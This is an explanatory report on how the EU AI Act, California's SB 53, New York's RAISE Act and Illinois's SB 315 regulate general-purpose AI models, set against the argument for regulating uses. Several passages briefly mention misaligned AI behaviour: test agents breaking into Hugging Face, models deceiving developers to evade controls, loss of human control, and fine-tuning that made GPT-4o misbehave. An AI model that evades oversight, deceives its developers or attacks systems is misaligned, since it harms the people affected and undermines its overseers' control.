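France took over as chair in 2022 and reversed this approach. Its draft imposed some duties on general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes, a category that could include almost any capable system. The Council agreed on a version of this in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate rules for the models themselves. How to regulate general-purpose AI remained one of the most disputed issues in the final negotiations, which ended in December 2023 with a 36-hour session. The finished law contains separate duties for general-purpose models.

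The intended-use approach still applies alongside those duties, but the Commission now interprets it very differently from the Slovenian draft. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that under draft guidance from May 2026, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose. The provider of a system without a particular purpose could therefore face the strictest duties, where in 2021 it would have had none. It can avoid them by excluding high-risk uses, such as hiring, in its instructions and advertising. An employer who still uses the system to rank applicants may then take on the provider's duties, despite knowing much less about the model.

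### Duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give other companies the information they need to build products on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models have only the last two duties, unless their model carries what the Act calls *systemic risk*.

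Systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as examples. Providers must also test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* includes risks from a model's development. This goes well beyond the original proposal, because a model can create such risks before anyone has a use for it.

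The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate this number with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

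The law uses compute so that regulators can identify the most capable models without listing their uses. Its *Recital 111*, which explains the threshold, calls compute one relevant approximation of a model's capabilities and says that their full range may become clear only once the model is in use. It provides for changing the threshold as training becomes more efficient and calls for regulators to add direct measures of capability. The European Commission can already designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can access.

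Training compute is an increasingly rough guide to a model's ability. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, after three years a model trained with only 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations could match an earlier one trained with 10²⁵. Some improvements need no training. The two settings that helped GPT-5.6 Sol with puzzle games changed only what it could remember, so they added nothing to its training compute.

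Small changes to a model can cause similar problems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute. This threshold spares thousands of small firms a lot of paperwork. But Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated subjects by training it on only 6,000 examples, which would have taken a tiny fraction of that compute.

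### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models, order changes and have a model taken off the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

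The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and education, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI safety components in products such as medical devices to August 2028. It kept the 10²⁵ threshold, which is still in the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*. The duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added late, are therefore enforceable more than a year before most of the use-based rules that the Act was originally about.

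Use-based rules also need regulators in every country. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026 only eight EU countries had told the Commission who their contact point for market supervision was, though the deadline was August 2025.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. An open letter to EU leaders, also described in the newsletter,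 warns that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

### Three state laws for AI developers

Three American states have passed laws that apply to developers of the most advanced models, whatever people use those models for.

| Law | Takes effect | Whom it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
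| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework (large developers), report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
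| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Duties similar to those in the other two states, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold ten times the EU's, and its revenue threshold spares small companies the heaviest duties. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected 100,000 people would not meet this definition, although the EU's use-based rules are meant to address that kind of harm.

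Large developers in California must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement applies even before a model has customers or a declared purpose. The law's duty to report incidents is narrower. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is therefore unclear whether a developer would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

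California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2%, compared with the EU's 3%. The audits in Illinois could matter more than the fines, because the California and New York laws mostly leave developers to assess themselves. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that no other state had required such audits.

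### The case for regulating uses

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, think regulators are right to concentrate on how people use AI. A model's developer can't know every setting in which people will use it, so making the developer responsible for each one would require something it can't do. Regulators in each field already know its risks, such as the harm from missed diagnoses in hospitals or the ways lenders discriminate. Many of their rules already apply whether or not a company uses AI.

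Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that companies competing by cutting safety is an old problem with a known solution. Their examples include steamboats, mines, garment factories, aviation and meatpacking. In each industry, companies could save money on safety because other people suffered much of the harm.

Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed roughly 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848. Passengers could compare fares and speeds but could not inspect a boiler. If a sound boiler added 50 cents to a $5 fare, an owner who installed one would lose customers to owners who didn't. A rule that requires every owner to install one removes that disadvantage. Congress first passed a law in 1838 that required inspections but set no standard for a safe boiler, and the explosions continued. In 1852 Congress required pressure tests and licenses for engineers and limited steam pressure, and deaths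 from explosions fell.

A sector rule can stop companies from competing by neglecting one danger but leave another unaddressed, as happened in meatpacking. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described conditions in Chicago's packing plants, Congress passed a meat inspection law in 1906. The law protected people who ate the meat but did little for the workers who packed it, who had no general federal safety law until 1970.

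Even use-based rules can be too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that labeling all of insurance or hiring "high-risk" treats software that reads scanned forms like software that decides who gets a job. Clear rules can also help a technology spread. After US regulators set out rules for small commercial drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

### Risks that use-based rules miss

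Sector rules cover harms that happen in a setting someone already supervises, such as a hospital, a bank or an airline. They probably cover most of the everyday harm AI can do. Epic's sepsis tool, for example, looked accurate in the company's own tests, and its faults became clear only in hospitals. A regulator who examined only the developer could easily have missed them.

When regulators supervise only the settings where a technology is used, none of them covers a model that does damage before it is put to use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so no hospital or bank regulator had any reason to examine them. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw little reason for countries to compete by lowering safety standards, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. A badly run hospital does mostly hurt its own country, but an agent with internet access can do its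 damage in another.

Regulating by intended use also misses criminals, who do not register their uses with anyone. The outside defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor favor, such as checks on who buys dangerous materials, still work against criminals, but their strength depends on how quickly defenders can improve them. If a new model suddenly makes attacks much easier, its developer may be the only one who knows in time to warn defenders.

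Sector regulators may also fail to recognize a fault that many products share. Suppose 200 products in different fields use the same model, and a flaw in it causes one serious failure a year in each. A regulator responsible for one product sees a single failure and may reasonably attribute it to chance, while someone who receives reports about the model itself sees all 200. The EU's requirement that model providers report serious incidents could help, but only if the companies that build on a model tell its provider what went wrong.

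Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to regulate uses, but they accept transparency requirements as an exception, and these make up much of what the three states impose. Neither the EU nor the states require a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before release, whereas IDx needed FDA authorization before it could sell software that checked the eye for a single condition.
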